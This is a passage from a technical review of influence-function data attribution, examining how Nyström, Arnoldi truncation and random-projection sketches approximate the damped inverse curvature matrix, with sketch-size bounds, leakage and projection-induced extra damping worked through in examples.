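Frangella and colleagues conclude that inverting a Nyström approximation directly is "rarely worth serious consideration", even with damping added. A small relative error ε requires capturing eigenvalues down to about ελ, and there may be very many of them. They recommend using the approximation as a preconditioner instead, to speed up an iterative solver that still multiplies by the exact F. The approximation then only has to capture eigenvalues down to about λ, and the solver typically reaches an error of 0.1% in about 30 iterations.

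For Llama-1 at a damping of 5, the effective dimension is at most about 8,000, so the theory guarantees that about 24,000 probes are enough for the preconditioner. Guaranteeing an average error of 10% from direct inversion could take up to 6 million probes. Both figures are upper limits, but even 24,000 probes, at one 14-gigabyte column each, would fill about 340 terabytes.

### Arnoldi iteration and influence functions

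Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, used truncation to apply influence functions to models with up to 300 million parameters. They found the leading directions by Arnoldi iteration, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies by the Hessian, making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. After 200 steps they restricted the Hessian to the space these vectors span, diagonalized the resulting small matrix, and kept the eigenvalues largest in absolute value, usually 10 to 100. They added no damping, so each direction they kept received the weight 1/σ, where σ is its eigenvalue, and every other direction received zero.

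Halko and colleagues say that Arnoldi iteration is sometimes more accurate than the randomized SVD for the same number of matrix-vector products. But Arnoldi has to compute those products one after another, it is prone to rounding errors, and its accuracy depends on the spectrum in ways that are hard to predict.

Once the method had found the directions, scoring took a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the time LiSSA needed. Finding them took 15 hours for the largest vision model, but this happens once per model.

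Schioppa and colleagues give two arguments for dropping the flat directions. The first concerns the quadratic function that is minimized by the shift in parameters when an example is reweighted. An error of size e in the shift along an eigenvector with eigenvalue σ raises this function by e²σ/2, which is small for small σ if e is fixed. But dropping the direction makes e equal to the whole correct shift, which is proportional to 1/σ for a given gradient component. The increase e²σ/2 therefore grows as the direction gets flatter.

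The second argument is stronger. If the estimated Hessian is equally noisy in all directions, the noise causes variance proportional to 1/σ² along each eigenvector, so the variance is largest in the flat directions. Truncation removes this variance but adds bias. Damping also limits the variance, by changing the factor to 1/(σ + λ)², and keeps the flat directions in the score.

### What the experiments tested

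Most of the paper's experiments sort examples by self-influence and check whether deliberately corrupted ones are ranked highest. The table gives the average precision, which is 100% if every corrupted example ranks above every clean one. The comparison method takes dot products of randomly projected gradients and ignores curvature.

| Task | Directions | Arnoldi | Random projection, no curvature |
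|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images, 800,000-parameter network | 10 | 84.0% | 87.7% |
| | 100 | 92.9% | 93.9% |
| German–English translation | 10 | 47.8% | 31.3% |
| | 20 | 54.4% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 images, 300-million-parameter model | 10 | 57.0% | 59.0% |
| | 20 | 57.4% | 59.2% |

Curvature helped considerably in translation but not on images. On the digits, the gap at 100 directions is 1 point, and the random projection's results have a standard deviation of 0.7 points across runs. Schioppa and colleagues suspected that minibatch noise had worsened Arnoldi's performance there, but computing the products on the full dataset gave almost identical results.

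They also filtered a noisy collection of 100 million sentence pairs. A translation model trained on the 10% with the lowest self-influence scored 30.8 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Selecting the data with random projection gave a score of 28.6, and no filtering gave 17.8.

These results show that the truncated scores are useful for finding bad data, but they are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate, because the paper does not compare individual scores with the effect of removing an example and retraining. On a network with 3,000 parameters, small enough to compute the exact Hessian, truncation with enough directions found mislabelled digits better than the exact inverse did. Schioppa and colleagues suggest that eigenvalues near zero had spoiled the exact inverse, which had no damping. Since an approximation can beat the exact inverse at finding mislabelled digits,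 success on this test doesn't measure how close the two are.

They also tried keeping the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, which have the largest weights in the inverse. The results were mixed, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says this performed worse and calls that curious. On the digits, ten such directions gave an average precision of 91.9%, compared with 84.0% for the ten leading ones. The advantage disappeared with 100 directions. The procedure was also much slower because each Arnoldi step needed its own run of LiSSA.

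Later work still uses truncation. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) builds its influence scores on the same low-rank inverse, typically with 200 iterations and about 50 directions. Klochkov and Liu point out that the damped inverse does nearly the opposite of truncation. It scales a direction with eigenvalue σ by λ/(σ + λ) relative to a direction with zero eigenvalue, where λ is the damping. For the language model OPT, with a largest eigenvalue of about 780 and a damping of 5, this shrinks the top direction to 0.6% of its size and leaves the flat directions almost unchanged. Truncation keeps the top direction and discards the flat ones.

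Klochkov and Liu suggest that the top directions represent general features of language, such as sentence structure, and that flatter directions represent more specific content. They took ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each, then measured how similar the sentences were using plain gradient dot products and using damped influence scores. Unrelated sentences generally looked less similar under the influence scores, so the paraphrases stood out more clearly. This fits their suggestion, but the experiment was small and did not test a truncated inverse. It also does not show whether flat directions help predict the effects of retraining.

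### Eigenvalues from a projected matrix

A random projection can also estimate the eigenvalues of F directly, using the eigenvalues of the small matrix GFGᵀ, where G is an m-by-d matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/m. Swartworth and Woodruff (2023), in *Optimal Eigenvalue Approximation via Sketching*, show that these estimates are too large by about the trace of F divided by m.

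The inflation comes from the many small eigenvalues of F. Together they add about trace/m to every diagonal entry of GFGᵀ, while their off-diagonal contributions mostly cancel, so the effect is close to adding a constant to every eigenvalue. The matrix QᵀFQ from a randomized SVD does not have this inflation because the columns of Q are orthonormal. Schioppa and colleagues found that random projection needed far more directions than Arnoldi iteration to recover the leading eigenvalues. They say this is because multiplying by the Hessian takes vectors out of the projected subspace, but uncorrected inflation may have contributed.

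Swartworth and Woodruff correct the bias by subtracting tr(GFGᵀ)/m from each eigenvalue. With a sketch size of order 1/ε², all the corrected eigenvalues are within ε‖F‖ of the true ones with probability at least 3/5. This holds even when F has negative eigenvalues. No method based on matrix-vector products can achieve this accuracy with asymptotically fewer products. The proof requires Gaussian projections, and it is an open question whether the same correction works for other common projections.

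Klochkov and Liu used this correction for their largest eigenvalues. For Llama-1, with a trace of about 40,000 and their suggested sketch size of 5,000, the inflation is about 8. That is only 0.5% of the largest eigenvalue but more than the damping of 5. If inflation were the only error, a true eigenvalue of 1 would appear as 9, and its inverse weight would be 1/14 instead of 1/6, which is 57% too low.

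Such small eigenvalues are still unusable after subtracting the 8, because the remaining error is of order ‖F‖/√m, or about 53, which is ten times the damping. Bringing ‖F‖/√m down to 5 would require a sketch size of about 560,000.

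## How large must a random projection be to preserve influence scores?

A projected curvature matrix can have badly wrong small eigenvalues and still give accurate influence scores. The projection distorts the gradients and the matrix together, and these distortions partly cancel in the score (Pg')ᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Pg). How well they cancel depends on the sketch size m. Hu and colleagues worked out how large m must be, and the sizes they found differ greatly from those the usual justification implies.

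### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss argument

By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, randomly projecting any n vectors to m numbers each, with m of order log(n)/ε², changes every distance between two of the vectors by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with high probability. Each dot product changes by at most about ε times the product of the two vectors' lengths. This m does not depend on the number of parameters and barely grows with the size of the dataset. For ε = 0.1, log(n)/ε² is about 850 for 5,000 gradients and about 1,540 for 5 million.

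In *Influence Sketching*, an early use of random projection in attribution, Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) ranked 2.3 million executable files in a malware classifier's training set by Cook's distance. This classical influence measure combines an example's prediction error with its leverage, or how unusual its features are. They used the lemma to argue that m need only grow with log n. But their separate argument for the accuracy of the scores requires the projected data to span nearly the same space as the original data, so m has to be at least about the numerical rank of the data.

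Two independent projections from 98,450 features to 5,000 gave scores with a correlation of 0.9995. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because both runs multiplied the sketched leverage by the same exactly computed prediction errors, which raises the correlation. Two sketches can also agree with each other when both are wrong by the same factor.

The lemma is still in use. *Traceprop* (2026) uses it to conclude that, for up to 100,000 examples at m = 4,096, attribution rankings are reliable to within a 21% distortion of dot products. For gradients of length one, this means an absolute error of up to 0.21, so a true dot product of 0.05 could be estimated as anything from −0.16 to 0.26. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces the loss of safe behaviour in language models to their training data, relies on random projection preserving dot products in expectation, a still weaker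 property that holds even for m = 1. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) goes further and analyses the variance of its sketch, but only for plain dot products of gradients.

These arguments don't cover the inverse. Suppose 5,000 training gradients are perpendicular and equally long, and F is the empirical Fisher. Each gradient g is then an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue ‖g‖²/5,000, so its undamped self-influence is 5,000. Suppose a Gaussian matrix P then projects the gradients to m = 1,000 dimensions. The projected matrix PFPᵀ is the average of (Pg)(Pg)ᵀ over the training set, so the sketched self-influences (Pg)ᵀ(PFPᵀ)⁻¹(Pg) average to the trace of (PFPᵀ)⁻¹(PFPᵀ), which is m. The average self-influence therefore falls from 5,000 to 1,000, even though the projection typically changes distances by only about 2%.

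*GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) is a paper on gradient compression that shares three authors with the later theory. It already acknowledged that the lemma does not fully justify projected scores, because multiplying by F takes vectors out of the projected subspace.

When Park and colleagues increased m, the LDS first rose and then fell, although the lemma suggests that a larger m should always help. They suspected that a smaller projection has a regularizing effect, which counteracts the loss of accuracy.

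### Without damping, m must reach the rank of F

The range of F is the space spanned by its eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues, and its rank is the dimension of that space. For the empirical Fisher, the range is the span of the training gradients. Hu and colleagues show that an undamped projection preserves the scores of all pairs of gradients in the range if and only if P sends no non-zero vector in the range to zero, which requires m to be at least the rank of F.

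If m is smaller than the rank, P maps some non-zero vector in the range to zero, because the range has more than m dimensions. A gradient along that vector has positive self-influence, but its projection and sketched score are both zero. The relative error is therefore 100%, so no guarantee of the form "within a factor of 1 ± ε" can hold for all gradients.

If P sends no such vector to zero, it acts on the range as an invertible change of coordinates. The change alters g, g' and F, but the alterations cancel in the undamped score. A Gaussian projection has this property with probability one as soon as m reaches the rank, so the sketched scores are then exact. (This assumes exact arithmetic. When m is barely above the rank, the projected matrix can be close to singular, and rounding errors grow.)

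The threshold is high for large datasets. A model with many more parameters than training examples usually has linearly independent training gradients, so the rank of its empirical Fisher is about n, the number of training examples. With a million examples, the projection dimension m would have to be about a million, and the projected Fisher PFPᵀ would have 10¹² entries.

### With damping, the effective dimension takes over

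Damping makes it unnecessary to preserve the flat directions accurately. For any damping λ above zero, Hu and colleagues prove that a sketch size of order

(effective dimension + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, to bound the error for all pairs of gradients in the range at once. The bound on the error is

ε √(gᵀF⁻¹g) √(g'ᵀF⁻¹g'),

where F⁻¹ is the inverse of F within its range. The proof has four steps:

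1. Write g = F^{1/2}y and g' = F^{1/2}y'. The exact score becomes y'ᵀF(F + λI)⁻¹y. The sketched score has the same form, with F replaced by G = F^{1/2}PᵀPF^{1/2}. The two would be equal if PᵀP were the identity matrix, which it is on average.
2. Multiply each eigenvector's direction by √(σ_j/(σ_j + λ)). The squares of these weights sum to the effective dimension. A standard result on random matrices then shows that, at the stated sketch size, PᵀP differs from the identity by at most ε/2 in every weighted direction.
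3. It follows that G + λI lies between 1 − ε/2 and 1 + ε/2 times F + λI in every direction. Where σ_j is far below λ, G may be a very poor copy of F, but λ dominates both sums.
4. Inverting preserves this closeness, so F(F + λI)⁻¹ and G(G + λI)⁻¹ differ by at most ε. Multiplying by the lengths of y and y' gives the bound, because the squared length of y is gᵀF⁻¹g.

A more common approach requires P to preserve every direction of F, including the flat ones, to within a factor of 1 ± ε. m must then be of order rank(F)/ε².

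The theorem covers projections with independent rows whose entries have no heavy tails, such as Gaussian or random-sign matrices. It gives no useful guarantee for a random mask, which keeps a random subset of the gradient's entries. If a gradient is concentrated in a few entries, a small mask will probably miss those entries. *dattri-LLM* (2026), an attribution library, offers random masks alongside the standard projections.

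For Gaussian projections, Hu and colleagues show that no sketch size of smaller order works for every F. Their example is a matrix with k eigenvalues equal to λ and the rest at or near zero, so its effective dimension is about k/2. With probability at least 1/32, a Gaussian projection with m at most k/ε² distorts some direction in the span of those k eigenvectors enough to cause an error of at least ε/32 times the undamped self-influence. The proof chooses the gradient after drawing P and points it along the direction that P distorts most. A guarantee for all gradients therefore needs this many dimensions, but a particular training gradient may need fewer.

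Llama-1's effective dimension is at most about 8,000, so with ε = 0.1 the formula gives a sketch size of up to 800,000 times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If that constant is 1, PFPᵀ would take up to 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per entry.

### What the guarantee allows

The error bound is ε times the geometric mean of two undamped self-influences, which can be far larger than the score. For training examples under the empirical Fisher, these self-influences have a simple value.

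If the rows of a matrix X are the n training gradients, then F = XᵀX/n, and the undamped scores between all pairs of training examples are the entries of n·X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, with the inverse again taken within the range. Statisticians call X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ the hat matrix, and its diagonal entries are the leverages that Wojnowicz and colleagues sketched. It projects vectors of n numbers onto the column space of X. If the n gradients are linearly independent, that space contains every vector of n numbers, so the hat matrix is the identity. Each example's undamped self-influence is then exactly n, and the undamped score between any two different examples is exactly zero.

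The bound therefore equals εn for any pair of training examples. With n = 5,000 and ε = 0.01, the allowed error is 50, whether the pair's true score is 100 or 0.

An error of 50 is large compared with most scores between examples. Suppose the damping makes the effective dimension 100. The average damped self-influence of the training examples is then also 100, but scores between different examples are usually much smaller. No eigenvalue of the matrix of damped scores exceeds n, so the mean square of an example's scores across the training set is at most its self-influence. For an example with a self-influence of 100, the root-mean-square score is therefore at most 10, and the guarantee allows an error five times that size. Even this guarantee requires a sketch size of order a million, 200 times the rank of F. The bound is also proportional to n for a given ε, so it becomes looser as the dataset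 grows.

The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every pair of gradients in the range simultaneously, including the pair that a given projection distorts most. The error for a pair that we choose before drawing P is usually much smaller, and a first-order calculation shows by how much. Let a = (F + λI)⁻¹g and a' = (F + λI)⁻¹g', with lengths |a| and |a'|. When m is well above the effective dimension, the error is approximately

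λ a'ᵀ(PᵀP − I)a.

For a Gaussian projection, this has mean zero and variance λ²(|a|²|a'|² + (aᵀa')²)/m. (The approximation omits a smaller, systematic error, which arises because projection also acts like extra damping.) Because λ|a|² is at most the damped self-influence of g, the standard deviation is at most √(2/m) times the geometric mean of the two damped self-influences, a bound that no longer depends on the number of training examples.

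The table compares the two results for n = 5,000, an effective dimension of 100 and two examples with damped self-influences of 100. The middle column sets the theorem's unspecified constant to one and ignores the δ term.

| Sketch size m | Error the guarantee allows for any pair | Standard deviation for a fixed pair, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,600 | 4.5 |
| 4,096 | 780 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 160 | 0.45 |
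| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.14 |

So projection can work much better in practice than the guarantee suggests. But the error for a fixed pair of examples depends on their self-influences, not on the score between them. At m = 4,096, an error of 2.2 is about 2% of a self-influence of 100, but 22% of a score of 10 between two different examples. Since attribution mostly uses scores between different examples, a sketch that gives accurate self-influences may still be too small.

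### Projecting the two sides of a layer separately

A dense projection matrix for a large model is too large to store. For a linear layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, projecting the gradient to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix with about 69 billion entries. Language-model methods avoid this by using the fact that the gradient is a sum over tokens of the layer's input activations times the gradients at its outputs. LoGRA, the baseline in *GraSS*, projects the activations and the output gradients to 64 numbers each, then multiplies the results to get 4,096. Its two projection matrices together have about half a million entries. *LoRIF* (2026) also starts from this two-sided projection.

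P is the Kronecker product of a projection P_A for the activations and a projection P_E for the output gradients. Hu and colleagues analyse this case for a curvature matrix that is also a Kronecker product, of an activation matrix A and an output-gradient matrix E. Without damping, P_A must keep at least rank(A) dimensions and P_E at least rank(E). With damping, each projection needs a size of order d/ε², where d is the effective dimension of its matrix, A or E. The effective dimension of A is computed with a damping of λ divided by the largest eigenvalue of E, and that of E with λ divided by the largest eigenvalue of A.

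The total sketch size is the product of the two sides' sizes, so it grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the number of dimensions by 10,000 instead of 100. If P_A distorts some activation direction by 10%, it distorts every combination of that direction with an output-gradient direction by 10%, however accurate P_E is. Each side therefore has to reach the target accuracy alone. Hu and colleagues argue that the larger size is necessary, although they prove a lower bound only for projections without this structure.

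At the sizes in common use, the theorem guarantees very little. With 64 dimensions per side and the constants set to one, it guarantees ε = 0.1 only if each side's effective dimension is at most 0.64, less than one full direction. *GraSS* explains why researchers do not use larger sides. With 256 dimensions per side, a layer's projected gradient would have 65,536 entries, and its projected Fisher matrix would have 4.3 billion.

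The theorem also assumes that F is exactly a Kronecker product. The layer-by-layer empirical Fisher in the *GraSS* experiments is generally not one, so the guarantee does not cover that combination. Hu and colleagues also leave EK-FAC as an open problem, because its corrected eigenvalues break the product structure.

### Leakage from gradients outside the range

The guarantees so far assume that both gradients lie in the range of F. Under the empirical Fisher, every training gradient does, but a new query's gradient can have a component outside the range, in directions where F is zero. That component contributes nothing to the exact score, because it is perpendicular to every training gradient and applying the damped inverse keeps it perpendicular. Projection can mix it with directions in the range and produce a false score, called leakage.

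The effect appears in a model with two parameters, where F has curvature 1 in the first direction and 0 in the second, and λ = 0.1. The training gradient is (1, 0) and the query gradient is (0, 1), so their exact score is 0. Suppose the projection adds the two entries of each gradient to get a single number. Both gradients become 1, the projected curvature is 1, and the sketched score is 1/1.1, or 0.91, which is also the training example's exact score on itself. Subtracting the second entry from the first would instead give −0.91.

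For a Gaussian projection, leakage adds variance but no bias. It averages to zero over repeated draws because the projection of a vector outside the range is independent of the projection of any vector inside it. The first-order formula gives leakage a standard deviation of about |a|b/√m, where b is the length of the query's out-of-range component. A query component of the same length along a direction with a small positive eigenvalue, far below λ, causes almost the same error, so leakage is an extreme case of the noise that flat directions already contribute.

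Hu and colleagues bound leakage for k queries at once. With m of order (rank + log(k/δ))/ε², it is at most

ε |g| b (1/λ + 2σ₁/λ²),

where |g| is the length of the training gradient and σ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of F. This sketch size depends on the rank again, not on the effective dimension. The factor in brackets also grows quickly as the damping falls. If λ is a hundredth of σ₁, the factor is 201/λ. But two gradients of lengths |g| and b can never have an exact damped score above |g|b/λ, so the bound only becomes informative when ε is below 1/201. For a rank of 5,000, that takes a sketch size of order 200 million.

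Typical leakage is far smaller. Since |a| is at most |g|/λ, the standard deviation of the leakage at m = 4,096 is at most about 1/64 of |g|b/λ, provided m is well above the effective dimension. This can still matter for queries unlike the training data, because the true scores of those queries are small. Leakage can also affect training examples if F is computed from only part of the dataset, because the gradients of the remaining examples may lie outside the range of F.

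Hu and colleagues prove a similar bound for two-sided projections when the query gradient is a single product of activations and output gradients. A language model's gradient is a sum of such products over many tokens. The bound applies to each token's term, but the errors may add up.

### Tests on small models

Hu and colleagues measured the approximation error in three settings: logistic regression and a small neural network on images of handwritten digits, and the image classifier ResNet-9 on two classes of CIFAR images. Each setting had 5,000 training and 500 test examples. F was the empirical Fisher, with a rank of at most 5,000, and P was a sparse random matrix. They repeated each measurement with five independent projections.

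The eigenvalues of F fell quickly in all three cases, so at moderate damping the effective dimension was far below the rank. As the theory predicts, the error started to fall once m reached the order of the effective dimension. The effect of leakage also shrank quickly as m grew. These results support scaling m with the effective dimension and suggest that the unspecified constant in the theorem is modest.

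These results are less informative about the accuracy of individual scores. Hu and colleagues divided each error by the geometric mean of the two undamped self-influences, as in the theorem. For two training examples with independent gradients, that divisor is 5,000, so a normalized error of 0.01 corresponds to an error of 50 in the score. The divisor does not depend on the damping, but heavy damping shrinks both the exact and the sketched score, so it can make the normalized error small even if the scores are of little use. Hu and colleagues point out this conflict. The damping that gave the best LDS was typically intermediate, and m then had to be 10 to 100 times the effective dimension for the LDS to come close to its best value.

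The published curves show the 95th percentile of the error, so 5% of the 2.5 million pairs of training and test examples can have larger errors. That is 125,000 pairs, or an average of 250 per test example. A test example's top-ranked training examples could all be in these pairs.

None of the three models is a language model, and the larger of the two neural networks has fewer than 5 million parameters. With only 5,000 training examples, a researcher can raise m to the full rank of F, which is impossible for a model trained on billions of tokens. The experiments used projections without the two-sided structure, so they do not test the 1/ε⁴ factor.

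*GraSS* tested LoGRA's two-sided projection on GPT-2, fine-tuned on 4,656 examples, and tuned the damping separately for each projection size. The LDS was 0.12 with 256 dimensions per layer, 0.18 with 1,024 and 0.23 with 4,096. It was still rising at the largest size, which suggests that 4,096 dimensions per layer were too few for this model. On the small digit network, where a dense Gaussian projection covered the whole gradient, going from 2,048 to 8,192 dimensions raised the LDS only from 0.41 to 0.43. But the LDS reflects every source of error, so neither result shows how much error comes from projection alone.

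The tests at larger scales do not measure the projection's error separately. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, computed influence scores from compressed gradients for GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They checked whether the top-ranked examples contained the grammatical pattern or fact in the query, which tests the projection together with the method's other approximations. *GraSS* used up to 4,096 dimensions per layer for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1 and a billion tokens of text. It measured speed and showed a training passage that matched a prompt about data privacy. The researchers had picked this passage from the ten highest-scoring examples after filtering out outliers. Whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for Llama-3.1 depends on the effective dimension of each layer, which the paper does not report.

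## Does projection push influence scores in a consistent direction?

Projection acts like extra damping. On average it lowers every example's self-influence, while scores between different examples can rise, fall or change sign. Averaging over more sketches does not remove this systematic error. The first-order formula for a projection's error leaves it out, because that formula has mean zero.

### Projection as extra damping

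In *Asymptotics of the Sketched Pseudoinverse*, LeJeune, Patil and colleagues (2022) worked out the size of this effect. For large matrices, a projected score with damping λ is close to the score that the full matrix would give with a larger damping μ:

(Pg')ᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Pg) ≈ g'ᵀ(F + μI)⁻¹g, where λ = μ(1 − D(μ)/m).

Here m is the sketch size and D(μ) is the effective dimension with μ in place of λ. The equation has exactly one positive solution for any positive λ, but we have to find it numerically because D depends on μ. The number of parameters does not appear in the equation.

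Rearranging the equation shows where the extra damping comes from:

μ = λ + (1/m) Σ μσ_j/(σ_j + μ).

A term in the sum is close to σ_j if σ_j is much smaller than μ, and close to μ if σ_j is much larger. Flat directions therefore add almost all of their curvature to the damping. The same accumulation inflates the eigenvalues of a projected matrix. No term exceeds σ_j, so μ is at most λ plus the trace divided by m. For Llama-1, with a trace of about 40,000, a damping of 5 and a sketch size of 4,096, μ is at most about 15.

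### An example with three eigenvalues

LeJeune and colleagues illustrate the formula with a matrix whose eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2 in equal numbers, a damping of 1 and a sketch size of 0.8d. The solution is μ ≈ 1.63, where D(μ) is about 0.31d. Substituting these values gives 1.63 × (1 − 0.31/0.8), which is about 1 and matches the damping.

| Eigenvalue | Exact weight, 1/(σ + 1) | Weight after projection, 1/(σ + 1.63) | Change |
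|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.61 | −39% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −24% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | −17% |

Projection multiplies the weight of a direction with curvature σ by (σ + λ)/(σ + μ). The weight shrinks by the largest fraction, D(μ)/m, where the curvature is zero, and by much less in sharply curved directions.

Because the shrinkage is uneven, it can change the order of two training examples. Suppose a query's gradient has a component of 1 along each of two eigenvectors, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 2. Training example A has a gradient of length 1 along the first, and training example B has a gradient of length 1.45 along the second. The exact scores are 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B. After projection they average 0.38 and 0.40, so B ranks above A, and averaging more sketches makes this wrong order more certain.

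Projection can change the sign of a score in the same way. A third training example, with components of 1 along the first eigenvector and −1.45 along the second, has an exact score of about +0.02 and a projected score of about −0.02. Removing this example would slightly hurt the prediction, but the projected score implies that removing it would help.

Self-influence is a sum of squared components with positive weights, so lowering the weights always lowers it. The Nyström approximation with added damping can overestimate self-influence but never underestimates it.

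### How much damping a projection adds

The increase in damping depends only on the ratio of m to D(μ):

| m/D(μ) | Increase in damping | Weight lost where the curvature is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 11% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 400% | 80% |

D(μ) is never larger than D(λ), the effective dimension in the sketch-size guarantee of Hu and colleagues. So if m is ten times D(λ), the damping rises by at most 11%.

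Researchers can estimate μ from the projected matrix without knowing the eigenvalues of F. LeJeune and colleagues show that μ is approximately m divided by the trace of (PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹, an m-by-m inverse that is already part of the ordinary calculation.

The formula also tells us how to correct the bias. To get scores with an effective damping of λ, we run the projected calculation with the smaller damping

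λ' = λ(1 − D(λ)/m).

In the three-eigenvalue example, λ' is 0.51. Dereziński, Pilanci and colleagues had already derived this correction in *Debiasing Distributed Second Order Optimization with Surrogate Sketching and Scaled Regularization* (2020), for regressions that many machines solve on separate sketches and then average. They proved that it removes the bias exactly for a specially designed sketch. In their experiments on house prices and CIFAR-10 images, it also worked well for ordinary Gaussian sketches. The correction can be large. In one test with m = 50, it reduced the damping from 10 to 4.06.

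If m is smaller than D(λ), the corrected damping is negative, because projection adds so much damping that some of it has to be subtracted. LeJeune and colleagues found that negative damping gave the lowest error in a regression that averaged 30 small sketches. But the noise grows rapidly as λ' approaches the point where the projected matrix becomes singular.

### Why a larger sketch can score worse

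Some attribution methods add no damping. When λ = 0 and m is below the rank of F, the equation requires D(μ) = m, so projection adds just enough damping to reduce the effective dimension to the sketch size. Patil and LeJeune (2023) use the same relation to choose the sketch size for a given damping. In *Asymptotically free sketched ridge ensembles*, they show that an average of many undamped sketches can match a regression with any chosen damping if the sketch size equals the effective dimension at that damping.

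If the spectrum is flat, meaning that F has rank R and all its non-zero eigenvalues equal σ, then μ = σ(R/m − 1), and every score between gradients in the range of F shrinks to m/R of its exact value. This is why the average self-influence of 5,000 perpendicular gradients falls to 1,000 when m = 1,000. If F has full rank, the factor is m/d, the order of shrinkage that *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) finds for self-influence in its own setting. Uniform shrinkage does not change the average order of the scores, so the bias is harmless for ranking in this case.

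Real spectra are not flat, and the amount of damping affects how well the scores predict retraining. A small sketch adds a lot of damping and a large one adds little. If intermediate damping works best, as Hu and colleagues typically found, the LDS should peak at the sketch size that produces it. This may explain why the LDS of Park and colleagues' undamped method fell when m became large.

*Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) supports this explanation. It found that the same method did poorly with 8,192 dimensions and little damping, but larger sketches gave a better LDS once the damping was tuned. The paper attributes the poor results to the projected curvature matrix being closer to singular when m is large. That fits the formula, since a nearly singular matrix has too little damping.

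A value of λ tuned at one sketch size may therefore be wrong at another. Hu and colleagues recommend choosing λ with a large sketch and then keeping m well above the effective dimension, where projection adds little damping. Tuning λ separately for each m also works if m is larger than the effective dimension at the best damping, because the tuning compensates for the extra damping. *GraSS* tuned λ this way for GPT-2, yet larger sketches still gave a higher LDS. Either the smaller sketches added more damping than tuning could offset, or most of the improvement came from lower variance.

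### Where the formula may fail

The theorem describes a limit in which m and d grow together in a roughly fixed proportion. It also assumes that:

- F has no negative eigenvalues, its largest eigenvalue stays bounded, and its non-zero eigenvalues stay away from zero;
- the entries of P are independent of each other and of F, with mean zero, equal variance and no very heavy tails;
- the two gradients do not depend on P.

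Language models are far from meeting the first condition. A sketch of 4,096 dimensions is less than a millionth of 7 billion parameters, and LeJeune and colleagues don't say how fast the error of their approximation shrinks. Training gradients under a Gaussian projection come closer, because we can ignore every direction outside the range of F and compare m with the rank of F instead. With 5,000 training examples and m = 4,096, the ratio of m to the rank is at least 0.8, close to the proportions in their experiments. *Precise expressions for random projections* (2020) contains a related result for undamped projections, but its extension to sketches larger than the stable rank (the trace of F divided by its largest eigenvalue) is only a conjecture. The stable rank is about 25 for Llama-1.

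Eigenvalues that decay towards zero, as they do in neural networks, are probably a smaller problem. LeJeune and colleagues say the theory can allow for them under extra conditions. The theorem doesn't cover the Hessian itself if it has negative eigenvalues.

The third assumption fails when someone examines only the highest-scoring examples. The formula gives the average for a pair chosen in advance, but high scores are more likely to contain upward noise.

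Other projections need their own formulas. If the rows of P are perpendicular and of equal length, the extra damping is smaller. In the three-eigenvalue example, the effective damping is 1.17 instead of 1.63, and A still ranks slightly above B. However, the two formulas differ only by a factor of 1 − D/d, which is almost exactly one for a model with billions of parameters. CountSketch, a fast sparse projection, behaved much like a matrix of independent entries in the paper's simulations.

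The subsampled Hadamard transform, another fast method, was less predictable. It works on vectors whose length is a power of two, so implementations usually pad shorter vectors with zeros. When d was just above a power of two, this padding added considerable damping. The theorem also doesn't cover two-sided projections of language-model gradients, because their entries are products of shared random numbers, so they are not independent.

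### Variance around the shifted score

The first-order result gives the average projected score but not its spread. To find the spread, LeJeune and colleagues need the average of the squared score, in which the sketched inverse appears twice. They add a small multiple of another matrix Ψ to F and differentiate the first-order formula with respect to that multiple. The derivative of an inverse contains the inverse twice, with Ψ in between, which is the product they need.

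If Ψ is the average of g'g'ᵀ over many queries, the result is the average squared score of a training example on those queries. It equals the average squared score at damping μ plus a term that comes only from the randomness of the sketch. Writing h = (F + μI)⁻¹g and h' = (F + μI)⁻¹g', that term is the average over queries of

(μ²/m) |h|²|h'|² / (1 − D₂(μ)/m),

where D₂(μ) is the sum of σ_j²/(σ_j + μ)². For large m, μ approaches λ and the denominator approaches one, which gives the main part of the earlier variance formula. For a single pair of gradients this is only a guide. It omits the earlier formula's second term, which can at most double the variance.

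In the three-eigenvalue example, projection lowers the average self-influence of a training gradient of length 1 along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 from 0.50 to 0.38, both for d = 60 and for d = 1,500. When each of the d eigenvectors is used as a query for this gradient, the typical noise in a score is about 0.34/√d, which is 0.04 for d = 60 and 0.009 for d = 1,500. In simulations at these sizes, the entries of the sketched inverse clustered more tightly around the shifted values as d grew.

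When the sketch is much larger than the effective dimension, the bias of a score is, to first order, −λ(D/m) times the dot product of h and h', and the standard deviation is about λ|h||h'|/√m. Whether the bias matters depends on its ratio to the standard deviation, which is about −D/√m times the cosine of the angle between h and h'.

With D = 100 and m = 4,096, and including the second variance term, the bias of a self-influence score is about as large as its noise. For two different examples with a cosine of 0.1, the bias is only 16% of the noise, and averaging about 40 sketches would reduce the noise to the size of the bias. For most scores between different examples, then, the error from a single sketch is mainly noise.

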